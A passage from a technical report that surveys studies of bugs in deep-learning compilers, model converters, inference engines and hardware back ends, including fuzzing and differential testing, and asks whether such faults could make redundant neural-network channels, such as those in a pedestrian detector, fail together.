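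Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, studied only TorchDynamo. They took closed issues from June 2024 to June 2025 that had a linked fix and found 123 distinct bugs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped classify the bugs, and two of the researchers reviewed all the results. Crashes accounted for 88 bugs, 28 made the compiled program's results differ from the uncompiled program's, and seven caused timeouts.

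Nearly half the bugs (57) occurred in symbolic execution, in which TorchDynamo steps through the Python instructions using placeholders instead of actual values. User-defined classes were the most common source of bugs, accounting for 32. In one case, a programmer had redefined equality for a class, but the compiled program used Python's standard comparison instead.

The two torch.compile studies used the same tracker over periods that overlap by about ten months, so they are not independent evidence, and some of the 28 inconsistencies may be among the 23 graph bugs that Li, Li and colleagues counted. Front-end bugs depend on how engineers write the Python code as well as on what the network computes. Two teams may therefore be more likely to trigger the same bug if they adapt the same published code than if each writes its own.

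Conversion to ONNX happens earlier, and both networks in the pedestrian detector go through the same converter. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined 200 closed issues, 100 each from the tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. In a third of the reported failures, the converted model did not behave like the original. About three quarters of the defects were in node conversion, the step that maps the framework's operations to ONNX operations. This mapping is not always one-to-one. For example, PyTorch's operation for finding the maximum of each row becomes two ONNX operations, one for the value and one for its position.

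Jajal and colleagues could not find a clear cause for the incorrect models, although the models whose behaviour changed shared some sequences of operations. They found that converter defects correlated with unusual models but not with changes to the ONNX specification. This is mildly reassuring for a pair of conventional networks, whose operations many people have already converted, but less so for a safety system that uses two novel designs.

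They also surveyed 92 engineers recruited through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with ONNX, 32 said they commonly had them. Of those 32, 19 reported crashes and 19 reported differences in performance between the original and the converted model. Only 16 engineers described how they dealt with such problems in enough detail to classify, and five of them mentioned testing by running the model. These proportions may not hold for engineers in general, because just 4% of those invited took part, and people who have had trouble with a tool may be more inclined to answer questions about it.

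### Engines that run language models

An inference engine is a runtime specialized for language models. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied five popular engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. From 2,488 closed issues labeled "bug", they drew a random sample for each engine, 958 issues in total, and kept 929. Two researchers developed categories of symptoms and root causes using half of the bugs, then classified the other half separately. Their agreement scores on the second half were 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for root causes, where 1 is complete agreement.

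Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms and unexpected outputs 13%. Only 1% were "silent errors", a term Liu and colleagues use more narrowly than this report does. Their 12 cases are hidden defects, such as a conversion tool that accepted a broken model file and wrote out a new one without warning. Most of the 122 unexpected outputs would also count as silent errors in the wider sense, since the engine returned a wrong answer and reported nothing. Unexpected outputs made up a larger share of the symptoms seen once an engine was running, at 121 of 664, or 18%.

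Although the engines gave no warning, many of these errors were obvious to a person. In 102 cases the generated text was wrong. It was garbled in 37 of them, meaningless in 20, far too long or too short in 15, and repetitive in 13. In the other 17, the text changed with the engine's optimizations or environment even with all randomness switched off. Users may overlook a fault that makes answers slightly less accurate, so such faults are probably under-represented. A pedestrian detector might output only a yes or a no, so its errors would not look garbled.

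The largest group of root causes (41%) was in the engines' own functions. In one case, a faulty implementation of a method for encoding word order caused vLLM to produce unexpected text. The environment, such as a particular type of chip or a library version, was involved in 29%, and configuration in 23%.

### Similar bugs are not the same bug

Liu and colleagues also compared the engines with one another. For each pair they calculated Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, between the two distributions of symptoms, and again for root causes. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the percentages of engine A's and engine B's bugs that fall into category i, and ā and b̄ are the averages of those percentages, then

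r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

The coefficient is 1 if the two lists rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It was above 0.9 for symptoms and above 0.5 for root causes in every pair. Liu and colleagues conclude that engines have common bug patterns despite their different implementations.

The correlation between engines does not show whether two engines in redundant channels would tend to fail together. It is calculated over categories of bug, whereas the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula is calculated over inputs. Two engines may have mostly the same kinds of bug without ever failing on the same input.

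Even as a comparison of bug types, the correlation for symptoms is less informative than it looks, because crashes dominate it. Across all five engines, the six symptoms have shares of 65%, 13%, 11%, 6%, 4% and 1%. If an engine had the same share of crashes but the other five shares in reverse order, with 1% unexpected outputs and 13% silent errors, its correlation with these figures would still be 0.93. A value above 0.9 therefore shows little more than that most reported bugs in every engine are crashes.

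The figure for root causes is more informative because no cause is as dominant as crashes are among the symptoms. The location of the bugs still varies by engine. Model conversion tools account for 54% of the bugs in TensorRT-LLM but 18% in llama.cpp, while in DeepSpeed operators are the most common location, with 27%.

Two engines can contain the same bug if one has copied code from the other or if both depend on the same component. For example, MLC-LLM compiles its models with TVM, so a fault in TVM could affect both a channel that runs on MLC-LLM and one that uses TVM directly. Finding out how often engines share bugs would require running the input that exposed each bug on the other engines, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

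### From bug counts to failure rates

Issue trackers do not record trouble-free use, so we cannot tell from the 116 wrong-output bugs in torch.compile what fraction of models it causes to give wrong outputs. Popular software also attracts more reports, so a compiler with many reported bugs may be safer than a little-used one with few.

Surveys also miss unreported bugs. Yuan and colleagues note that crashes are easier to detect and report than silent errors, so the true share of silent errors in TorchDynamo would be higher than the 23% they found. Tests of torch.compile also suggest that silent errors are underreported. Five automatic testing tools together detected only 26 of 77 known wrong-output bugs, and a new tool that Li, Li and colleagues based on their survey found 23 that the developers had not known about.

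Researchers choose closed issues or completed fixes for these samples, so developers have since dealt with nearly all the bugs in them. A car on the road is at risk from the bugs that remain in the version it uses. Du and colleagues found that developers took 20.6 days on average to close a report of an actual bug in TVM and 164.8 days in nGraph. Any product built during that time, or in the unknown period before the first report, could contain the bug.

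None of the surveys recorded how many different networks a bug affected. The closest evidence is the number of duplicate reports. Of the 160 wrong-output issues that PyTorch's developers confirmed, 34 repeated a bug that someone had already reported, and Du and colleagues counted 66 duplicates among the reports on four of their five compilers. Some toolchain faults have therefore probably affected at least two users, who may well have been running different models. This is weak evidence, because one person can report a bug twice, and a typical report contains a few lines of code that reproduce the problem rather than the whole model. Even if two users did hit the same bug, their models need not have failed on the same input, whereas two redundant channels would have to do so for the car to miss a pedestrian.

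## Fuzzing and differential testing of compilers

Fuzzing can find bugs that no user has yet run into and reported to an issue tracker. A fuzzer generates large numbers of random inputs for another program and watches for failures. The input to a neural-network compiler is a network, so the fuzzer has to generate networks. It also has to recognize a wrong answer, although nobody knows in advance what a random network should compute. Most fuzzers check answers by differential testing, which runs the same computation through two implementations and treats any disagreement as a possible bug.

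### Generating networks that a compiler will accept

Compilers reject most randomly assembled graphs before reaching the code that a tester wants to exercise. *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a graph of two operations. The first adds two arrays, p and q, which must have the same shape. The second joins the sum to another array along one axis, so the two must match in every other dimension. If p and q have four dimensions each, and a generator picks every length at random from 1 to 10, their shapes will match on average once in 10,000 attempts. A generator that discards its failures therefore wastes nearly all its time, and the valid graphs it finds tend to be simple.

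*NNSmith* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) solved this with a fuzzer of the same name that grows a graph one operation at a time, starting from a single placeholder. Each kind of operation has a short specification that lists the conditions on its inputs and gives a formula for its output's shape. NNSmith picks an operation at random, looks for a place in the graph where the data types fit, and passes the remaining conditions to a constraint solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a list of equations and inequalities. It inserts the operation only if the solver finds a solution.

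Without extra constraints, NNSmith's solver tends to return the smallest value allowed, so most arrays would have length 1 in every dimension. NNSmith therefore makes the solver choose each length from a random range, such as 2 to 3 or 4 to 7, because many bugs appear only with particular shapes. One TVM bug crashed the compiler when a network added an array of shape 1 × 1 × 48 to the output of a convolution, but not when the added array was 1 × 1 × 1.

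Random weights can also make comparing outputs pointless. In 56.8% of the 20-operation networks that NNSmith generated, some operation produced an infinity or a "not a number" value, for example by taking the square root of a negative number. NNSmith gives each risky operation a penalty that is zero when its inputs are safe and grows as they become less safe. For a square root, the penalty is the sum of max(−x, 0) over all inputs x. The fuzzer then adjusts the network's inputs and weights to reduce the penalty, much as training reduces a network's error. This succeeds for 98% of networks and takes a few milliseconds.

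### Finding a second answer

The comparison method is older than NNSmith and also works on real networks. *CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) used Keras, a programming library that could run the same trained model on TensorFlow, CNTK or Theano. It ran 30 published models on these back ends and found 12 bugs, seven that changed the models' outputs and five that caused crashes.

One of the seven was in batch normalization. The correct formula divides by √(v + ε), where v is the stored variance and ε is a small constant, but the CNTK code divided by √v + ε. If ε is 0.001 and v is 1, the two divisors differ by about 0.05%. If v is 0.0001, the correct divisor is about 0.033 and the wrong one is 0.011, so the result is about three times too large. The image classifier InceptionResNetV2 gave inconsistent classifications for 580 of 5,000 photographs, and CNTK labelled a Petri dish an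 analog clock. The same bug changed a dog-breed classifier's individual answers, but the classifier's accuracy was 29.9% on both TensorFlow and CNTK, so a test that compared only accuracy would have missed the fault.

NNSmith compares a compiled network's output with uncompiled PyTorch's, which Liu, Lin and colleagues trusted more because more people had tested PyTorch. When the outputs differ, NNSmith recompiles the network without optimization. If the optimized and unoptimized versions also give different outputs, the fault must be in an optimization.

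NNSmith found 72 bugs: 40 in TVM, 12 in ONNX Runtime, 10 in TensorRT (NVIDIA's compiler) and 10 in PyTorch's ONNX exporter. Of these, 55 were crashes and 17 were wrong results. One wrong result came from TVM simplifying ⌊(x mod y)/i⌋ × i mod z to (x mod y) mod z. The division rounds down, so multiplying by i does not always undo it. If x mod y is 5, i is 2 and z is 10, the original expression gives 4 and the simplified one gives 5.

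Differential testing, like a comparator between two redundant channels, cannot detect a fault that both implementations share. If PyTorch and the compiler under test both call cuBLAS to multiply matrices, a bug in cuBLAS will change both results equally. Fuzzing may therefore miss faults in the components that toolchains share. Comparing results across different kinds of hardware helps, since a library normally uses different routines on each. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) describes FlashFuzz, a fuzzer that compares a library's CPU and GPU results.

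### False alarms

FlashFuzz reports a possible bug when the two outputs differ by more than a relative tolerance of 0.01 and an absolute tolerance of 0.001, values that earlier researchers also used. Legitimate rounding can still cause a false alarm, as in an example from Liu, Lin and colleagues where a sigmoid, whose output approaches 1 for large inputs, is followed by an operation that rounds down to a whole number. One correct version of the network may compute exactly 1 for the sigmoid and another a number just below 1, so the outputs after rounding down are 1 and 0.

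*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) measured the problem on hand-written GPU routines. Tests using PyTorch's default tolerances flagged 24% of correct runs of routines from one library, Liger-Kernel. The reference was often less accurate than the routine under test. In one case the true value was about 0.00146491. Liger-Kernel returned 0.00146484, but the test rejected it because the PyTorch reference, computed in a 16-bit format, was 0.0018158.

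Other tests are too loose. One in vLLM allowed absolute and relative errors of 0.5 each and passed code that corrupted the output for some sequences of text. For one normalization routine Shi examined, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 0.125 on awkward ones, so no single tolerance suited both. From the histories of 11 libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about two and a half times as often as they tightened them.

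Shi's tool calculates, for each input, how far legitimate rounding could move each output. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code on each of two GPUs. On one of them it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. Someone must write down where each routine rounds, which is practical for a library but harder for a large compiled network.

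### Published models and the ONNX optimizer

Random networks can expose faults that no real network would trigger. *OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) therefore ran 130 models from the official ONNX collection through the ONNX Optimizer, which simplifies ONNX graphs, and compared each model's outputs before and after. When the outputs differed, it applied the optimizer's 47 rewrites one at a time to find the one responsible.

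Of the 15 bugs found, 12 caused crashes, two silently changed outputs and one produced only a warning. One of the two silent bugs was in the rewrite that folds batch normalization into a convolution. In EfficientNet-Lite4, an image classifier, the optimizer replaced the normalization with a string of separate additions and multiplications instead of merging it into the convolution, and the classifier's output labels changed. The other silent bug was an unannounced upgrade of the model's file format, which coincided with changed labels in 11 kinds of image classifier.

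Neither bug changed any classifier's first choice. The differences were all among the top five or top ten labels, and for six of the 11 classifiers they affected only 0.02% of 5,500 images, or about one image per classifier. Louloudakis and Rajan say the optimizer should not change outputs because it does not alter numeric precision, but differences this small might come from rounding in a different order. The changes to object detectors matter more for safety. In the YOLOv3 detector, the boxes drawn by the optimized and original versions overlapped by only 85% on average, although the object labels stayed the same.

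### Google's campaign on XLA

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest case, Google's search for faults in its own compiler. The compiler, XLA:TPU, is the version of XLA for Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The work has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, with another 103 under review. Most of the fixed bugs produced wrong numbers without raising an error.

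XLA:TPU had an extensive set of tests before this work began. More than 40,000 test definitions expand to nearly 200,000 cases covering different number formats, shapes and layouts, and running them all once on every supported back end takes well over a million runs. The bugs escaped partly because the compiler can fuse operations in a huge number of ways, and for each fusion it chooses tile sizes, memory buffers and other settings. Engineers also tend to write tests for the difficult cases they have already thought of. Other faults only make a long training run converge slightly worse, and repeating such a run for every compiler change would cost too much.

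Google's fuzzing developed in three stages. In the first, a generator built small random programs by starting from the shape and type of the output and working backwards to inputs that could produce it. These programs were good at exposing faults in individual parts of the compiler but seldom resembled real models.

The second stage used real fused operations from Google's production models. Google already had an automatic tuner that tries many tile sizes on the most important of these operations to find the fastest. The engineers added a check that compares the output for each tile size with the output for the compiler's default, which added almost no compute because the tuner was already running. The check compares the same compiler under different settings, so it cannot detect a fault that affects every setting.

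In the third stage, groups of AI agents read the compiler's source code, wrote fuzzers for particular parts of it, and drafted fixes. Other agents checked that each apparent bug came from a valid program. A fuzzer might generate a sum that starts from a nonzero value, which XLA's rules do not allow. The reference and the TPU would then give different results even though neither had a bug. Human engineers had to approve every change. At first the agents found mainly crashes, until the engineers directed them towards silent errors.

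Such searches are becoming cheaper. In an update to *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, the compiler engineer Lebar (2026) estimated, with very large error bars, that new releases of Anthropic's model and coding tool had cut the cost of finding a medium- or high-severity bug to perhaps a fifth of what it had been days earlier.

Cano and colleagues sorted the bugs that Google fixed through fuzzing by the part of the compiler at fault:

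| Part of the compiler | Share of bugs | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level code for the TPU's main cores | 43% | Comparing signed numbers as if they were unsigned |
| Simplifying and rewriting the graph | 25% | Index overflow in nested slices of an array |
| Converting and emulating number formats | 14% | Leaving out a conversion to a narrower format |
| Code for the cores that handle sparse data | 10% | Packing numbers wrongly when converting them to integers |
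| Hand-written kernels | 8% | Duplicating a transpose |

These shares depend on both where the agents looked and where the bugs were. Because the engineers steered the agents away from crashes, the results cannot show what proportion of XLA's bugs are silent.

### An index that writes to two places

One bug that the agents found and fixed involved scatter, an operation that writes values into chosen positions of an array. To write one value into an array of N elements, the compiler made a list of the positions from 0 to N − 1, compared each one with the requested index, and wrote the value wherever the two matched.

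If the index was an 8-bit integer, the compiler also stored its list of array positions in 8 bits. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the list repeated after 256 entries, and the entry for position 261 became 261 − 256 = 5. Writing to position 5 of a 300-element array therefore also overwrote position 261. The fix converted the index to 32 bits before making the list.

This fault does damage only at some indices. In a 300-element array, the entries for positions 256 to 299 become 0 to 43. Any index from 0 to 43 therefore writes to two places, while an index from 44 to 127 writes only to the right one. If a network calculated the index from its input, only some images would trigger the fault, and a short test might easily include none of them.

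### Locating faults that vanish on inspection

Comparing final outputs shows that a model has gone wrong but not where, and more than 40% of the production graphs that Cano and colleagues sampled have over 10,000 nodes. Google's tool cuts the graph into its fused pieces and runs each one separately on a TPU. It compares the result with an unfused version on the same hardware and, if those disagree, with a slower software interpreter that follows XLA's definitions. To avoid false alarms, the tool works backwards through each piece to find a safe range for every input, and the interpreter imitates the TPU's approximations of functions such as exp and log. Cano and colleagues consider this effort essential because even a 5% false-alarm rate would make engineers ignore the results.

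Finding the faulty operation inside a fused piece is harder, because its intermediate values stay in the chip's registers. Breaking the piece apart to save these values to memory changes the code that the compiler generates, and the bug often disappears. Google's tool leaves the piece intact. It pauses the chip, steps through the code, and compares each intermediate value in the registers with the interpreter's.

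The tool found one such bug in code that calculates rounding residuals. The code converts a 32-bit number x to 16 bits and back, then subtracts the result from x to see how much the conversion lost:

r = x − f32(f16(x)).

For x = 0.1, the nearest 16-bit number is about 0.0999756, so r should be about 0.0000244. XLA normally keeps intermediate values in 32-bit registers, which is usually harmless because it preserves more digits. Here it skipped both conversions and calculated 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. All 131,072 residuals came out as zero, while on the reference platform at least 93.7% were nonzero. When engineers split the fused piece, the compiler saved the intermediate value in 16-bit memory. This performed the missing rounding, and the results matched the reference exactly.

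### Two faults that reached customers

Google's customers ran into two of the bugs that the fuzzers had found. In the first, a customer's evaluation metric dropped by a factor of 100 after an updated compiler fused a convolution with a reduction, an operation that adds up many values. The compiled code processes the output in tiles and may visit the same tile several times. It should store its partial sum on the first visit and add to that sum on later visits, so it keeps a small record in memory of the tiles it has visited. To save a few bytes, the compiler omitted this record when one of the loops ran only once, even if another loop returned to the same tile. In this case another loop ran twice, and the second visit overwrote the partial sum from the first. If the two visits contributed 3 and 4, the code would return 4 instead of 7.

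The daily fuzzing had flagged this fault a few days before the customer's problem became an emergency, but it had not yet been fixed. The second fault was in a similar summing loop, which prepared its memory for a new sum only at the start of the loop instead of at the start of each group of inputs. A customer's nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored items most similar to a query, silently lost about 30% of its top-ranked results. This time a fix was already under way, and it restored more than 99% of the top 1,000 results.

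Both cases show that silent faults found by fuzzing can seriously damage real products. However, Cano and colleagues describe one customer in each case and do not say whether other models compiled with the same version of XLA failed too.

### Known bugs that fuzzers miss

Fuzzers also overlook many faults, as the torch.compile survey showed. Of the five that Li, Li and colleagues tested on known wrong-output bugs, the best two, NeuRI and WhiteFox, each detected 12. DeepConstr found six, and Opera and NNSmith found four each. Their combined score of 26 out of 77, or 33.8%, varied widely by type of bug:

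| Type of bug | In the test set | Detected by at least one fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Translating operations into simpler ones or low-level code | 33 | 17 |
| Handling memory | 22 | 6 |
| Capturing or reusing the graph | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

The fuzzers missed every graph bug, mainly for two reasons. They usually compile a network and run it once, but triggering four of the 15 bugs required a different procedure, such as running the compiled network repeatedly. Triggering most of the others required Python or PyTorch features that direct a program's execution without doing arithmetic, and fuzzers rarely include these in their networks.

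The failures on individual operations are more worrying for safety testing. The fuzzers missed 16 bugs in the first row of the table. For 13 of these, at least one fuzzer had included the faulty operation in its networks but had not used the extreme number or unusual setting that triggers the bug. Testing a network's operations in ordinary cases therefore does not show that they will work in rare ones.

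AlignGuard, the tool that Li, Li and colleagues based on their survey, uses a language model to extract the trigger from each past bug report and work it into PyTorch's existing tests. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 new bugs it found, marked 14 as high-priority and had fixed 10 by the time of the study. Twelve concerned memory. In one, a program joined two arrays, x and y, into a third and swapped two columns of the third. The compiled program also swapped the columns of x, which should not have changed. These results suggest that faults cluster around known triggers, although a tool that starts from old bugs is more likely to find similar ones.

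### Triggers that different networks share

Pham and colleagues counted how many of their 30 models each fault affected. From these counts it is possible to calculate how often two different models, picked at random from the 30, would both be affected:

| Operation or setting at fault | Models affected | Chance that both of two models are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Organization of convolution parameters | 18 | 35% |
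| Padding at the edges of an image | 15 | 24% |
| Batch normalization | 11 | 13% |
| Average pooling | 3 | 0.7% |

Three of the four rows combine two related bugs, and the faults span several versions of Keras and different back ends, so the true chance that models share a single bug on one toolchain is lower. The models are also less diverse than two channels chosen by a careful designer would be, since 13 of them classify the same set of photographs and several are closely related. Still, the table is direct evidence that a fault in a common operation can affect many different networks, though it does not show that they would fail on the same image.

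Faults like these are probably easier than most to catch before deployment. The inconsistencies that Pham and colleagues found appeared on 21.9% of inputs on average, so comparing a few hundred outputs between two back ends would normally expose them.

A bug triggered by particular shapes is less likely to affect two different designs. XLA's overwritten sum, for example, occurred only in a certain fusion where one loop ran once and another ran twice. But if two teams train the same published architecture on different images, their networks will have identical operations and shapes. The different weights will have little effect on the compiler's choices, so the networks will probably share this kind of fault.

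The skipped 16-bit conversion is triggered by how a program is written. Ordinary image classifiers do not calculate rounding residuals when they run, but some methods of training networks for low-precision hardware do. Two teams that use the same code for such training could both have the fault, even if their networks are very different. For the index bug to affect both networks, each would have to perform a scatter with an 8-bit index on a long enough array, and the input would have to select an affected position in each.

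Triggers that seem improbable can become common when software changes. A month after Liu, Lin and colleagues reported one of the bugs that NNSmith found, TVM users ran into it. At Google, a tile size that only the tuner uses today may become the compiler's default in a later version. A toolchain update could therefore activate the same dormant fault in two channels at once.

Fuzzing still cannot measure how often faults affect deployed models. NNSmith chooses its networks and inputs to exercise as much of the compiler as possible, so the fraction of its tests that fail does not indicate how often a car's detector would fail on camera images. Google comes closest to measuring the number of models affected. Its agents insert a check into the faulty part of the compiler, then compile a representative set of production models to see whether any of them reaches it. A model that does may still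 give wrong answers only on certain inputs, and Cano and colleagues do not publish totals. A fuzzer can show that s, the chance in the earlier formula that an input triggers a shared fault in both channels, is above zero for some pairs of networks, but it cannot estimate how large s is.

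## Experiments that run one model through different frameworks, compilers and devices

Other experiments use ordinary trained networks instead of invented ones. Researchers keep a network's weights fixed, change one part of the deployment path, and count how many answers change on the same images or questions. They could also check whether two different networks change their answers on the same inputs, which is what matters for redundant channels.

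### DeltaNN

*Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations* (Louloudakis, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, describes DeltaNN, a tool that runs such experiments on image classifiers. DeltaNN takes three widely used networks, MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It obtains each network from four frameworks: PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. It then converts each copy into the formats of the other three, usually through ONNX, which makes 12 conversions per network and 36 in all.

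DeltaNN then compiles the networks with TVM at three levels of optimization and runs them on four GPUs, from a server card to a phone-class board. Each version labels the same 5,500 ImageNet photographs, and DeltaNN compares its top label for each with the original version's.

Changing the optimization level or the GPU never changed a top label, even though the highest level allows TVM to break the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic to gain speed. The optimization level did affect running time, and made one network 81% slower on the phone-class board, so two channels could miss a deadline together without mislabelling anything.

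Finding no changed labels in 5,500 images does not rule out rare faults, since the true rate of changes could still be as high as one in 1,800 at 95% confidence. The compiler fault in the earlier pedestrian example affected one input in 100,000, so a test of this size would have had about a 5% chance of triggering it. All versions also passed through TVM, so the comparison could not detect a TVM fault that affected every setting and device.

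Conversion between frameworks was much less reliable. Of the 36 conversions, 11 crashed, 10 preserved every label, and 15 produced a network that ran normally but labelled some images differently. Four of these 15 changed 2.7% to 9.7% of the labels, and the other 11 changed 32% to 100%.

Earlier papers on this work give lower maxima, because they cover fewer conversions or different setups:

| Version | Networks and conversions | Largest share of labels changed |
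|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper, 2022 | Four networks, two conversions (both to TFLite) | 37%, ResNet101 from PyTorch to TFLite |
| DeltaNN paper, June 2023 | Three networks, 12 conversions | 72%, conversion unclear |
| Thesis, 2025 | Three networks, 12 conversions | 100%, ResNet101 from TFLite to Keras |

The workshop paper, *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment* by Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, also gives a figure of 57%, but that compares a converted network with TensorFlow's official TFLite version, which has different weights. The 72% comes from *A Differential Testing Framework to Evaluate Image Recognition Model Robustness* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023), which attributes it to one conversion in the results and to another in the conclusions. The thesis is the latest account, so 100% is the figure to cite. That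 failure is also the least worrying for safety, because nobody would deploy a network after seeing its label change on every test image.

### What went wrong in the conversions

Louloudakis built a second tool, FetaFix, to find and repair the faults behind the 15 altered networks. It first checks how the images are prepared and what input size and layout the converted network expects. It then compares the original and converted networks layer by layer. Some difference in intermediate values is normal, so FetaFix measures that difference on images both networks label alike, then looks for layers where it differs significantly on images they label differently. Starting with the most suspicious layer, FetaFix copies weights, settings or pieces of the graph from the original, and keeps a change only if it brings the labels closer to the original's.

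Preprocessing, the step that scales pixel values before they enter the network, caused at least part of the problem in nine of the 15 cases. A converted network still needs its original preprocessing recipe, because it learned from images prepared that way. But frameworks publish different recipes, and an engineer may reasonably use the new framework's. In five networks the converter had made no mistake, and restoring the original recipe repaired them completely. One of these was a MobileNetV2 in which 83% of labels had changed.

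Four networks had the wrong input size. When Louloudakis converted ResNet101 from PyTorch to TFLite and changed the expected image size from 224 to 299 pixels a side, the conversion finished without a warning and 37% of labels changed. The earlier workshop paper reported the same percentage for the same conversion, so its figure may also have reflected a wrong input size.

Three networks had a layout fault that resembles the hypothetical pooling bug. The converter added a step that rearranges the input from colour, row, column order to row, column, colour order. If this step swaps rows and columns by mistake, the network receives an image reflected about its diagonal. Size checks don't catch the error because the image is square, so the array still has the right shape.

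Altered weights caused the smaller discrepancies. When InceptionV3 was converted from TensorFlow to TFLite, its weights shifted by only 0.0003 on average, yet 4% of labels changed. Some changes were minor, such as "scooter" to "moped", but one photograph went from "black grouse" to "bee". Copying the original weights back removed every difference. The 2023 paper suggested that the converter had copied the weights incorrectly. The thesis traces the shift to TensorFlow's TFLite converter, which silently quantized the weights by default, and to a later step that mishandled the result. The conversions to TFLite therefore changed numerical precision, which the experiment was meant to hold fixed.

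The 100% case occurred instead because the converter had given ResNet101 extra outputs and added faulty padding at the edges of some arrays.

FetaFix fully repaired 12 of the 15 networks and reduced the share of changed labels in two others to 0.33% and 1.5%. The repairs also held on a second set of 10,000 images. It could not repair ResNet101 converted from TensorFlow to TFLite, because the two versions used different releases of ONNX and their layers did not match. It found 755 differences between the original and converted networks, but only 462 affected the labels. Many of the rest were different ways to write the same calculation, such as a multiplication and an addition in place of batch normalization.

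### Several networks, one conversion

Eight of the 12 conversions changed labels in at least one network, and six of the eight did so in more than one:

| Conversion | MobileNetV2 | ResNet101 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow to TFLite | 9.7% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| TensorFlow to Keras | 48.9% | 34.9% | Crashed |
| PyTorch to TensorFlow | 68.2% | 73.9% | Crashed or unchanged |
| PyTorch to Keras | 47.2% | Crashed or unchanged | 32.4% |
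| Keras to PyTorch | 83.4% | 36.0% | Crashed or unchanged |
| Keras to TFLite | 49.3% | 3.1% | Crashed or unchanged |

Some of these rows share a cause. The TFLite converter's altered weights and the layout fault, which Louloudakis traced to the tool onnxmltools, each affected all three architectures. This is good evidence that one conversion fault can affect networks of quite different designs.

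The thesis does not report whether the networks went wrong on the same images, but in two rows the shares of changed labels are so large that they must overlap. In one row, 68.2% of labels change in one network and 73.9% in another. These add up to 142.1%, so both networks' labels must have changed on at least 42.1% of the images. For Keras to PyTorch, the minimum is 19.4%. A changed label is not always an error, since the original may have been wrong, but most of the originals were right.

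Faults this large are also the easiest to notice. In the PyTorch-to-TensorFlow row, the wrong preprocessing recipe explains both networks' results, and any accuracy test would expose it. The TensorFlow-to-TFLite row is closer to the kind of fault that could go unnoticed. The row's figures are consistent with MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3 both changing their predictions on anywhere from 0 to 240 of the same 5,500 images. If the changes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 23 images. The true overlap is probably higher, because a small shift in the weights mostly affects images near a network's decision boundary, and some images are ambiguous for any classifier.

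In another experiment in the thesis, a tool called MutateNN planted faults in compiled versions of seven image classifiers. It made 21 kinds of change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" in the code for a GPU. Faults in conditions like this one made labels differ between devices on up to 90.3% of images. The same faulty source code can therefore do much more damage on one chip than on another, so testing on a single device may underestimate the damage.

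### Chips from different makers

DeltaNN's four GPUs all ran code from one compiler, whereas Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, changed the vendor's software along with the chip. They recombined pieces of about 4,000 published PyTorch models into 100,000 new ones and ran these on accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei and on an Apple Mac, with the same number formats throughout. Some 87,840 models ran on all five. They counted a model as inconsistent on a device if its outputs differed from NVIDIA's by more than a small tolerance. The share of inconsistent models was 0.2% on AMD, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei and 14.1% on the Mac.

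Some of the causes were bugs, such as one on the Mac where the operation that pads an array overwrote existing values with corrupted data once the padding passed a certain length. In other cases there was no correct answer, such as when a model divided an integer by zero and each chip returned a different number. The models were random combinations with random inputs, so these percentages, like a fuzzer's failure counts, do not measure rates in real use.

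The failures that occurred on more than one vendor's chips are more relevant to redundancy. PyTorch's older compiler hung on a few models on every platform, and Wen, Ma and colleagues traced this to an optimization step in PyTorch itself. PyTorch's newer compiler uses the same code generator, NVFuser, for NVIDIA and AMD chips. Only on those chips, it failed on three models because NVFuser gave two inputs of a function the same name. Redundant channels that use this compiler on an NVIDIA chip and an AMD chip therefore share a code generator, though a designer might assume that their toolchains were separate. These particular faults stop the program, so an engineer would see them.

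The choice of chip can appear to make little difference to a large language model's results. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used the vLLM engine to run seven models on both NVIDIA and AMD servers, and each model's overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The rate at which one model invented facts differed by 2.6 points between NVIDIA and AMD, but it differed by nearly as much, 2.4 points, between two identical NVIDIA servers.

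An eighth model, DeepSeek V3.1, was an exception. It invented facts in 14.4% of the relevant answers on AMD chips, compared with 6.4% to 8.4% on NVIDIA, though only with documents of one length. Roig suspects the version of vLLM, which was about two months older on the AMD servers. The preceding model, DeepSeek V3, showed almost no difference between the chips. If Roig is right, V3.1 triggered a toolchain fault that V3 did not.

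### Language models on different engines

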